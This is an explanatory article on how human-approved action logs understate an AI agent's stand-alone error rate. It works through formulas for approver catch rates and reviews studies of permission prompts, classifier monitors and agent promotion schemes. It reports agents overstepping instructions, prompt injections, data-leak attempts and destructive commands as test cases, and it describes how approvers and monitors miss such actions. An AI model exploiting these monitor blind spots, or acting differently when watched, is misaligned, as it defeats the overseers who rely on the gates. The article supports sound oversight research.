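# The selective labels problem in judging AI agents from human-approved action logs

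## What does an approval log record, and what does it leave out?

The selective labels problem arises in statistics and machine learning when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. The same problem now affects AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to carry out tasks through tools, such as by sending a message or changing a database. Many organisations let an agent act only after a person has approved the action, so their records contain results only for approved actions. These organisations want to know how the agent would perform with nobody checking it, which also depends on what the blocked actions would have done.

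### One approval step

Most agents in commercial use have some point at which a person can step in, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models in working agents. Some agents pause before each consequential action. Others have a person look at the result afterwards, or run freely until a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation, halts them. *PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service through which scientists run large computations on shared clusters with the help of AI agents. The service gives users approval controls over agent actions that alter something rather than only read it.

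Suppose an agent that handles customer accounts proposes to refund a customer 900 dollars. The refund is a proposed action until the approver, who is a person or in some systems another model, rules on it. If the approver allows the refund unchanged, the company pays 900 dollars, and the approval log gains a row with the proposal, the decision and whatever followed, perhaps a note from the accounts department that the order had cost 90 dollars. If the approver blocks the refund, the company pays nothing. The approver can also rewrite the refund from 900 to 90 dollars, and the log then records the outcome of a 90-dollar refund. Blocks and rewrites are both called interventions.

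Suppose the agent makes 10,000 proposals. The approver passes 9,604 of them unchanged, blocks 236 and rewrites 160. Of the actions that run unchanged, 100 cause harm.

| Approver's decision | Proposed actions | Outcome of the action as proposed | Other outcome in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 9,604 | Recorded: 100 harmful, 9,504 harmless | None |
| Blocked | 236 | Missing | What followed the refusal |
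| Rewritten | 160 | Missing | What the approver's version did |

Dividing 100 by 9,604 gives 1.04%. This is the approved-action error rate, the share of actions approved unchanged that caused harm or failed.

The rewritten rows are easy to misread because each contains an outcome. An analyst who counts every action that ran would divide by 9,764 instead of 9,604 and credit the agent with the approver's 160 corrections. This mistake is hard to avoid when a log keeps only the final version of each action, because nobody can then tell the agent's refund from the approver's.

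An intervention does not prove that the proposal was bad, either. Approvers also block actions that they do not understand or that a colleague has already taken care of. For each of the 396 interventions, the log records the approver's judgement but not the harm, if any, that it prevented.

### Harm if the action runs

Statisticians reason about missing results of this kind with potential outcomes, which are what would happen if a given action ran, whether or not it did. Let Y = 1 if a proposed action would cause harm or fail when run exactly as proposed, and Y = 0 otherwise. All 10,000 proposals have a value of Y, including the 900-dollar refund that the approver cut to 90. Let D = 1 if the approver passes the action unchanged, and D = 0 if the approver blocks or rewrites it. The log contains Y only when D = 1.

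*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out the same rule for bail, lending and hiring, with NaN ("not a number") in place of the blank. Its model also separates features in the dataset from features that the decision-maker knew but the dataset lacks. An approver who spoke to the customer an hour earlier may block a refund for a reason the log doesn't record. Two proposals can therefore look identical in the log even though the approver had good grounds for treating them differently.

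In this notation the approved-action error rate is P(Y=1 | D=1), the probability of harm given approval. The question about the agent alone concerns P(Y=1), the stand-alone error rate: the share of proposed actions that would cause harm or fail if all of them ran as proposed. An identity connects the two rates:

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | D=1) × P(D=1) + P(Y=1 | D=0) × P(D=0)

With the counts from the example, this becomes

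P(Y=1) = 0.0104 × 0.9604 + P(Y=1 | D=0) × 0.0396

The log supplies every number on the right except P(Y=1 | D=0), the share of the 396 blocked and rewritten actions that would have caused harm if they had run as proposed. Collecting more rows would not reveal this rate. After 100,000 proposals at the same rates, the log would have 3,960 blanks instead of 396. In statistical terms, the log alone does not identify the stand-alone error rate, which means that no amount of this data would fix it at a single value without further assumptions.

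The two rates would be equal if the blocked and rewritten actions were, on average, as harmful as the approved ones, as would happen if the approver decided at random. When an approver picks out harmful proposals better than chance, the approved actions are less harmful on average than the full set of proposals, so the 1.04% understates how often the agent would cause harm on its own. This difference grows as the approver gets better at spotting harmful proposals.

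The notation also relies on two assumptions, which D'Amour (2025) spells out for human decisions generally in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. The outcome of a case must depend only on the decision applied to it, not on who or what made that decision, and not on the decisions made in other cases. These assumptions seem harmless for a single refund, since 900 dollars leave the account whether a person or a rule released them. The second is much less safe in a long task, where the agent's tenth proposal may depend on what happened to its ninth. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, a framework for judging changes to a running agent from its existing logs, add that an agent told about a gate may act differently even before the gate has intervened. If so, removing the approver changes what the agent proposes, and a stand-alone error rate computed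 over the old proposals describes a situation that will not recur.

### Where the name comes from

Economists encountered this problem in wage data. A researcher studying what determines the wages people could earn can observe wages only for people who work, and they are not a random sample. In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman proposed estimating each person's probability of working and using that estimate to build a correction term for the wage equation. The correction depends on an assumption about how the unmeasured influences on working and on wages vary together. To be credible, it generally also needs a variable that affects whether a person works but doesn't affect the wage.

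Lenders face the same gap, because applicants they reject never get the chance to repay or default. Credit analysts call filling this gap "reject inference". Similarly, doctors often order a confirming test, such as a biopsy, only when a first test looks suspicious. A study that evaluates the first test only on biopsied patients therefore omits most of the ill patients the test missed. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

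The term "selective labels" is more recent. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) for data in which people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Their main example was bail. Whether a defendant fails to return to court can be observed only if the judge releases the defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample of those who come before the judge. The paper also proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in judges' release rates to compare algorithms with judges.

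De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, described how using only the observed outcomes changes the question. An analyst who wants to estimate the chance of an outcome for a given case instead estimates it for cases that a human had already selected because they expected a particular outcome. For agents, "will this action cause harm?" becomes "will this action, which an approver judged fit to run, cause harm?" The paper's data came from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the data show whether a child was living away from home within 730 days only for those reports.

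De-Arteaga and colleagues also noticed that some kinds of case may never produce a label. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released murder defendants to learn from, however long the records run. An approver who blocks every proposal to delete a customer database creates the same kind of gap. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes can be observed.

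Bail decisions include something like a reviewer's rewrite of an agent's proposed action. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that judges in the United States, besides detaining someone, can release them without conditions, release them under supervision or other conditions, or set a sum of money as bail. If a supervised defendant returns to court, that does not show whether the same defendant would have returned unsupervised. Similarly, if a reviewer reduces a 900-dollar refund to 90 dollars and the smaller refund succeeds, that does not show whether the larger one would have succeeded.

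The selective labels problem is more severe for agents than in most earlier settings. A bail algorithm typically replaces the judge with another rule that would still detain some people, but removing an agent's approver lets every action through, as if a court began releasing every defendant.

D'Amour's experience shows why it matters whether a new policy is stricter or looser than the one that produced the data. As a graduate student, he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning in small-scale lending, where human loan officers had made the past decisions. When an officer had made a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to check which decision was right, but it had no such record for loans that the officers had refused and the algorithm would have made. Zhao and colleagues reach the corresponding rule for agents. A permissive gate's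 log can be enough to assess a stricter gate, provided that the log keeps the right fields and the operator has settled how to count a stop. Assessing a looser gate from a stricter gate's log, including the loosest case, in which there is no approver, requires either evidence about similar cases that did run or an acceptance of bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data and assumptions allow.

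### Promotion on a supervised record

These gaps matter mainly because organisations have begun to treat approval logs as a track record, not just an audit trail, and designers of agent systems encourage this. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) suggests that repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that certain decisions can safely be made without approval, and that frequent overrides may call for tighter constraints.

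The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) applies a similar idea to promotion, ranking agents from "Intern" to "Principal". A "Junior" agent needs human approval for every action. To become a "Senior" agent, which acts first and notifies people afterwards, it must spend at least four weeks with more than 95% of its recommendations accepted. The agent in the running example, at 96.04%, would meet that acceptance threshold, though it would also have to pass other gates, including penetration testing, a record free of critical incidents and sign-off by the business owner. The framework's list of gates labels the same 95% figure as accuracy, but people can accept recommendations that are wrong. In one experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people using a conventional approval prompt accepted 66 of 120 unsafe requests.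 The incident gate can also mislead, because an agent may have a clean record only because a person blocked its worst proposals.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, are more alert to this. Their design promotes an agent one skill at a time, based on its correction rate, the share of outputs in each batch that a human had to correct. To be promoted, the agent needs a rate that is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three batches before. A person must authorise the promotion, and if the system has a validated quality scorer, enough of the outputs must also pass it. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend monitoring reviewers with planted test cases. This is a sensible precaution against missed errors, but even with an attentive reviewer, it doesn't show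 what the corrected outputs would have done if left uncorrected.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a more elaborate scheme. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, with accuracy weighted at 25%, safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each, and efficiency at 15%. An agent starts with permission only to read and list. With a score between 41 and 70 it may also write, and a human approves its high-risk actions. Between 71 and 90 it executes and modifies things itself while the system flags anomalies for review, and above 90 it has full access with an audit afterwards. To enter a tier, an agent must score five points above the tier's lower limit, so it needs a score of 76 throughout the 50-action window before its high-risk actions no longer require routine human approval. In the record used to calculate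 that score, high-risk actions ran only after a human had approved them.

Human rejections affect the score by capping its safety component, so a 30% rejection rate limits safety to 70. In the running example, the 236 blocks would cap safety at 97.64, which lowers the agent's maximum overall score by less than half a point. Even a 30% rejection rate lowers that maximum by only six points, to 94, well above the 76 the agent needs. AWS also sets a separate minimum for safety but doesn't say what it is. The cap is reasonable in that more rejections mean less autonomy, but it is a crude measure of danger. A blocked duplicate email counts as much as a blocked deletion of customer records, and the formula doesn't estimate what either action would have done.

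The 50-action window has a second weakness, which is its small sample size. If one proposal in a hundred leads to recorded harm, as in the example, and harms occur independently, about six in ten windows will contain no recorded harm. A longer window would fix this, but it would not solve the problem of the blocked actions.

As well as using the supervised record, AWS tests each change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools in a staging environment. These tests include attempts to trick the agent into leaking data, and a single unauthorised tool call in those adversarial tests keeps the new version out of production. The system also adds a few synthetic cases with known correct behaviour to live traffic. None of these tests requires an approver to have allowed the action, so they can cover behaviour that the log omits, to the extent that the test cases resemble the actions that approvers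 block. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes making a mixture of sources the norm, with protected execution logs, hidden evaluations, adversarial tests and human review, on the principle that an agent must not be able to certify its own evidence. Protecting a log against tampering is useful, but it does not make the log complete. In the running example, the 396 outcomes would still be missing even if every row were genuine.

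*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a gateway that learns which actions it may allow without asking, using a supervisor's approvals and denials but no data on outcomes. The model assumes that the supervisor has a hidden level of tolerance f(x) for each combination x of action and context, and that the probability of approval is Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. After each decision, the gateway updates its estimate of f for that action and similar ones. If the supervisor refuses a command that drops a database table, the gateway also lowers its predicted probability of approval for a command that empties one. The gateway allows an action if this probability is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the probability is below a lower threshold, and otherwise asks the supervisor.

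This is a coherent way to reduce interruptions. In Ou's simulation, which used 18 tools, 1,500 decisions and a synthetic supervisor, the gateway settled 68% of actions by itself during the validation phase, with 97.3% accuracy. But accuracy means agreement with the synthetic supervisor, and a "false allow" is an action that this supervisor would have refused. The simulated actions have attributes such as reversibility but no consequences. So the gateway estimates P(D=1), the probability that a person would approve, for each kind of action, and does not use P(Y=1).

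A supervisor's tolerance for an action may not match the harm it causes. A supervisor may approve a routine-looking command that destroys a backup, or refuse an alarming one that would have done nothing. Ou's model gives recent decisions more weight to follow changes in a supervisor's tolerance. If the supervisor grows careless, the gateway will therefore allow more. Ou reports that once the model is confident about a kind of action, the gateway stops referring it to the supervisor, and later changes in the supervisor's tolerance for it go undetected. When the model has learned to block a kind of action, those actions never run, so no outcome can correct it.

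## How does the approver's accuracy shape the error rate in the log?

The gap between the approved-action error rate and the stand-alone error rate depends on the approver's catch rate and false-block rate. The catch rate, c, is the share of harmful proposed actions that the approver blocks or rewrites, and the false-block rate, f, is the share of harmless ones that it blocks or rewrites. In diagnostic testing, c is called sensitivity and 1 − f is called specificity.

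### From the approver to the log

Let h stand for the stand-alone error rate. A share h of all proposals is harmful and the approver lets 1 − c of those through, so h(1 − c) of all proposals are both approved and harmful. The approver stops a share hc of all proposals rightly and a share (1 − h)f wrongly, and everything else runs. Dividing the harmful approvals by all approvals gives

approved-action error rate = h(1 − c) / [1 − hc − (1 − h)f]

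The running example has h = 4%, c = 75% and f = 1%. Of 10,000 proposals, 400 are harmful. The approver stops 300 of these and 96 of the 9,600 harmless ones, for a total of 396 interventions. That leaves 100 harmful actions among the 9,604 approved, an error rate of 1.04%. The table changes only the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Interventions | Harmful actions that ran | Approved-action error rate |
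|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96 | 400 | 4.04% |
| 13.6% | 150 | 346 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 296 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 75% | 396 | 100 | 1.04% |
| 90% | 456 | 40 | 0.42% |
| 99% | 492 | 4 | 0.04% |

The agent is the same in every row, but the log understates its error rate more as the approver gets better. The log's error rate equals the agent's own only when c equals f. An inattentive approver therefore produces a log whose error rate is closer to the agent's own, though such an approver is a poor safeguard.

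This also makes comparisons between agents misleading. With an approver who catches 90% of errors, the agent above has a logged error rate of 0.42%. A much safer agent, with a stand-alone error rate of 1%, would have a logged rate of 0.87% with an approver who catches 13.6%. A manager who chose the agent with the lower logged rate would pick the less safe one.

### Working back to the stand-alone rate

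An analyst who knows the catch rate can reverse the calculation. The share of all proposals that were approved and harmful equals h(1 − c), so

h = (share approved and harmful) / (1 − c)

In the running example that share is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. A catch rate of 75% gives h = 4%, a catch rate of 50% gives 2%, and a catch rate of 13.6% gives 1.16%. For a fixed log, assuming a weaker approver gives a lower, less cautious estimate of h, because it implies that the interventions included fewer harmful proposals.

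The log also sets an upper limit on the approver's accuracy. Even if all 396 interventions stopped something harmful, another 100 harmful actions ran, so c cannot exceed 396/496, or about 80%. If the company tested its approver and measured 89%, the formula would give h = 9.1%, which would require about 809 stopped harmful proposals, more than twice the number of interventions in the log. In that case, either the test was easier than the real work or the log's count of harms was too high.

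A second formula uses only the approver's decisions, which helps when harm surfaces months later or nobody records it. Interventions make up a share hc + (1 − h)f of all proposals, and solving for h gives

h = (intervention share − f) / (c − f)

Here that is (3.96% − 1%) / (75% − 1%) = 4%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from imperfect test results. Researchers now use it for AI models that grade other models' work, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in that setting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the sensitivity and specificity usually have to come from a calibration set, a collection of cases with known true labels.

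When harm is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in f because harmless proposals far outnumber harmful ones. If the analyst believed that f was 2% instead of 1%, the estimate of h would fall from 4% to 2.7%. A weak approver makes the correction even more sensitive to errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the denominator, c − f, as a standard measure of test quality called Youden's J, and warns that the correction becomes unstable when c − f is small. An error of one percentage point in the intervention share moves the estimate of h by about 1.4 points when c is 75%, and by almost eight points when c is 13.6%.

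The correction cannot recover the error rate if the checker detects none of the failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applied the correction to a model that checked a production transaction agent's conversations and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper argues that a near-zero flag rate from such a checker is uninformative about the true error rate. This is right as long as the checker's sensitivity to the failures that actually occur is unknown, since a checker that cannot detect one kind of failure will flag none of them, however many there are.

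When the log records harm, the analyst needs to measure only one of c and f, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula requires both. The log supplies two independent numbers, the share of proposals that were approved and harmful and the share that met an intervention, so measuring either c or f lets the analyst work out the other and h. Measuring both provides a check. If tests of the approver gave c = 75% and f = 2%, the first formula would give h = 4% and the second h = 2.7%. The analyst would then know that at least one of the measurements does not describe the approver behind the log, or that the count of harms is wrong.

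### Planting dangerous actions

To measure the catch rate, someone has to show the approver actions known to be dangerous and count how many are approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Its auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that reads each proposed action and blocks those it labels dangerous.

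Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier allowed.

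The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. For an agent with h = 4% and f = 1%, that decline would raise the approved-action error rate from 3.4% to 3.8%, so an unchanged agent would seem to get worse over the session.

The 13.6% is an average over many people who each saw one dangerous command, so it does not describe any particular approver. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than a developer guarding a live database. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones might have fooled even more people. Anthropic was also using the test to justify a product decision. I would be surprised if that explained a gap of 75 percentage points, but it is a reason to repeat the test elsewhere.

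In real use, according to the same article, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject 39% of them. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve command prompts by reflex. The contrast does suggest that people examine plans more carefully, but other factors may contribute, since most commands are probably safe and a user may reject a plan just because another approach seems better. In any case, one person can have very different catch rates for different kinds of decision.

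Some approved actions run without human review. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. If a log counts such actions as approved, the catch rate for them is zero.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The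 sample was also not random, since it included only flagged sessions from accounts that share their data.

OpenAI has tested a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. Auto-review is a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex can work freely. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. The 99.3% figure covers three categories of attack. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers also considered many of the extra misses minor. On a set of hard monitoring cases the figure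 was 96.1%, but Auto-review got credit there for rejecting any action in a trajectory, the full sequence of actions in one task, whereas the formulas need the catch rate for a single action.

On real internal traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to test safety because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous requests. The approval rate therefore mainly measures how rarely the system interrupts work.

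Few studies measure an approver's catch rate and false-block rate on the same people. Yan (2026) measured both in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who ruled on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, a catch rate of about 60%, and 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false-block rate of about 6%. Overreach made up 39% of the proposed actions but only about 21% of the approved ones, so the study reproduces the gap between the two error rates in a setting where it is known which actions were overreach.

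### Do planted actions resemble natural ones?

The formulas require the approver's catch rate on the harmful actions this agent actually proposes, but a test with planted actions measures it on actions the tester chose, which approvers may catch more or less often. In Yan's study, participants stopped 79% of attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport. An approver and an analyst can also disagree about what counts as an error, and many participants may have welcomed the call.

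Catch rates vary similarly in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced a plausible defect that the visible checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, but success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The overall catch rate would be about 42% if those two defects were equally common, but under 15% if nine in ten were the harder one to catch.

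Asking approvers how well they did is not a reliable way to measure their accuracy. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five.

The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode illustrates the problem for automated approvers. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its authority. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far higher rates of both kinds of error on deliberately ambiguous tasks and attributed the difference to the workload.

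The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real actions, so sampling error alone leaves any rate between about 9% and 30% plausible. Each of these actions had also been refused by an employee or flagged by someone later. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which means it has the same selective labels problem it was meant to solve. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to recognise, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

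The approver's accuracy also depends on how often dangerous actions appear. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, but laboratory experiments have produced similar results. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

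The difference between those two miss rates greatly changes the estimate of h from an approval log. In the running example, h would be 3.3% if the approver missed 30% of harmful actions. A miss rate of 12% would put h at 8.3%, which is too high to be consistent with the log's 396 interventions. A company that tests its approvers with a concentrated batch of dangerous actions will probably overestimate their catch rate, and therefore overestimate how dangerous the agent is.

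Planting the actions sparsely in ordinary work avoids this, but only if the planted actions look real. Airports score their screeners in a similar way, by projecting stored images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. Professional screeners judged that 34% of the images contained visible artefacts or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot artefacts will score well without being any better at finding weapons.

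Planting can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding fake targets to a simulated screening task led participants to find more of the targets but almost tripled their false alarms. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a similar but short-lived effect after an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that telling approvers they have just missed a planted action could raise their catch rate for a while. A rate measured during such a period should not be applied to last year's log.

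### What a low intervention rate means

A low intervention rate can equally be a sign of a good agent or an inattentive approver, but several of the promotion schemes described earlier treat it as a sign of a good agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

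The 97% approval rate for Claude Code is consistent with very different rates of harmful proposals, and we can't tell from it alone which is right. Suppose, for illustration, that real users reject 13.6% of harmful actions, as the paid testers did. If they never reject harmless actions, a 3% rejection rate implies that 22% of proposals are harmful. If they reject 2.5% of harmless actions, 4.5% of proposals are harmful, and if they reject 3% of harmless actions, none are.

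False blocks can reverse the ranking of two agents. An approver who catches 75% of harmful actions but also blocks 5% of harmless ones accepts 94.3% of proposals from an agent with a stand-alone error rate of 1%. That agent misses the 95% acceptance threshold in the Cloud Security Alliance's framework. An agent with a stand-alone error rate of 4% meets the threshold, at 98.5%, if its approver catches 13.6% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of harmless ones.

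An organisation that tracks outcomes as well as acceptance can tell a good agent from a careless approver, provided that somebody notices the harm. Per 10,000 proposals, the first log would contain 25 harmful approved actions and the second 346. Hidden defects in code, however, may go unnoticed for a long time.

False blocks are another reason supervised records can make agents look worse than they are. If approvers had the rates in Yan's study and 4% of proposals were harmful, they would intervene in about 8% of cases, and roughly 70% of those interventions would stop something harmless. Counting every intervention as an agent's error would make its error rate look about twice as high as it is.

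Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes a broader version of this case. It describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Inattention alone would not explain both changes, since watching an agent less should not make it succeed more often.

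An interruption rate depends on the user's style of supervision as well as on the agent's mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Other reasons were that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), that the user already had enough help (7%), that the user wanted to take the next step personally (7%), and that the requirements had changed (5%). Experienced users interrupted about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users, largely because experienced users let the agent run and stepped in later instead of approving each step.

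This is good evidence that intervention counts exaggerate agents' errors and that many agents could take on longer tasks. But an approval log can still understate harm, because an agent may be capable of far more work than people assign to it and still propose, once in a few hundred actions, to delete something irreplaceable. The success rates also reflect human help. In the sessions behind Anthropic's figures, people still intervened 3.3 times on average in December, and the success rate includes the effect of their corrections.

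## How large was the gap where rejected cases were later observed?

Some lenders, hospitals and payment companies have learned what happened in cases they would normally have refused or left untested. Their records show how wrong an estimate based only on accepted cases can be. Researchers who study bail, or who simulate the crash a safety driver prevented, have to infer such outcomes.

Rearranging the identity that connects the two error rates gives the size of the error:

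gap = share rejected × (error rate among rejected cases − error rate among accepted cases)

In the running example, the gap is 3.96% × (75.8% − 1.04%) = 2.96 percentage points, the difference between the agent's own 4% and the log's 1.04%. The gap is small if the approver rejects very few cases or if the rejected cases are hardly worse than the accepted ones.

### Loans that lenders would normally have refused

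During part of 1997, a British lender gave credit to almost everyone who applied for one of its products, to learn how the whole pool of applicants would behave. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used the records of 12,208 of these applicants. They counted a loan as bad if the account went to debt recovery within 12 months, and 35% did.

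Crook and Banasik compared strict lenders with lenient ones by building a scoring model from the Scottish applicants and using it to rank the 9,668 applicants from England and Wales, 33.4% of whom turned out bad. The table shows what a lender would have seen if it had accepted only the applicants ranked safest.

| Applicants accepted | Bad loans among those accepted | Gap from the true 33.4% |
|---|---|---|
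| Safest 20% | 10.8% | 22.6 points |
| Safest 40% | 15.1% | 18.3 points |
| Safest 60% | 21.6% | 11.8 points |
| Safest 80% | 28.0% | 5.4 points |
| Everyone | 33.4% | None |

The strictest lender would have believed that about one applicant in nine was a bad risk, when the true figure was one in three.

People who supervise agents usually approve far more than 80% of proposals, so the bottom of the table is the closer comparison, and the gap for agents is probably also small in percentage points. But harmful actions are usually much rarer than bad loans, so a gap of a few points can make the true rate several times the observed one. For a lender that refused one applicant in five, the true rate would have been 1.2 times the observed rate. In the running example, the approver intervenes in one case in 25, and the true rate is almost four times the observed rate. That approver is also much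 better at picking out bad cases than the scoring model was. About 76% of the interventions stop something harmful, compared with 1% harm among the approved actions. Among the loan applicants, 55% of the riskiest fifth turned out bad, compared with 28% of the rest.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender where several of the researchers worked. Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including some to people it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that had passed Monedo's usual process. Sampling error on the 66% is only about two points either way, so it cannot explain the 27-point gap. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If those rates also held for this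 period, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted.

The gap was much smaller at a Belgian mail-order company that sold goods on short-term credit, which Verstraeten and Van den Poel studied in *The Impact of Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance and Profitability*. The company's scoring model rejected about 12% of orders, but staff reviewed many orders separately and could overrule it. The default rate was 1.62% for orders that the model accepted and staff did not review, and 5.33% for 2,009 orders that the model rejected and staff accepted. Even if all the orders the model rejected had defaulted at the higher rate, the overall rate would have been about 2.2%, compared with 1.7% for all orders the model accepted and the company filled.

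That calculation probably understates the gap, because staff chose those 2,009 orders from the model's rejections and turned down 3,228 others. A company that let a second reviewer release some of an agent's blocked actions would have the same problem, since it would see outcomes only for the blocked actions that looked safest to the reviewer.

Verstraeten and Van den Poel conclude that the missing cases have a limited effect on credit scoring. Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, likewise found "only a minimal difference" in accuracy at the lender's own cutoff between a model built from accepted applicants and one built from all applicants. These findings are about how well a model learns from accepted cases. The missing cases matter more when measuring how well a model performs.

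Crook and Banasik's results, from the same lender, show that missing cases can distort a model's evaluation much more than its training. At the lender's usual cutoff, a model trained on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.782 across all applicants, and a model trained on everyone had 0.784, so the missing cases had done almost no damage to what the model learned. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. But when the first model was tested only on accepted applicants, it appeared to be 76.2% accurate, while its accuracy across all applicants was 70.8%. For a lender that accepted only the safest fifth, the corresponding figures were 89.3% and 70.2%. An approval log could similarly be good enough for training a better agent or a better gate, and still produce a badly wrong estimate of how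 often the agent causes harm.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

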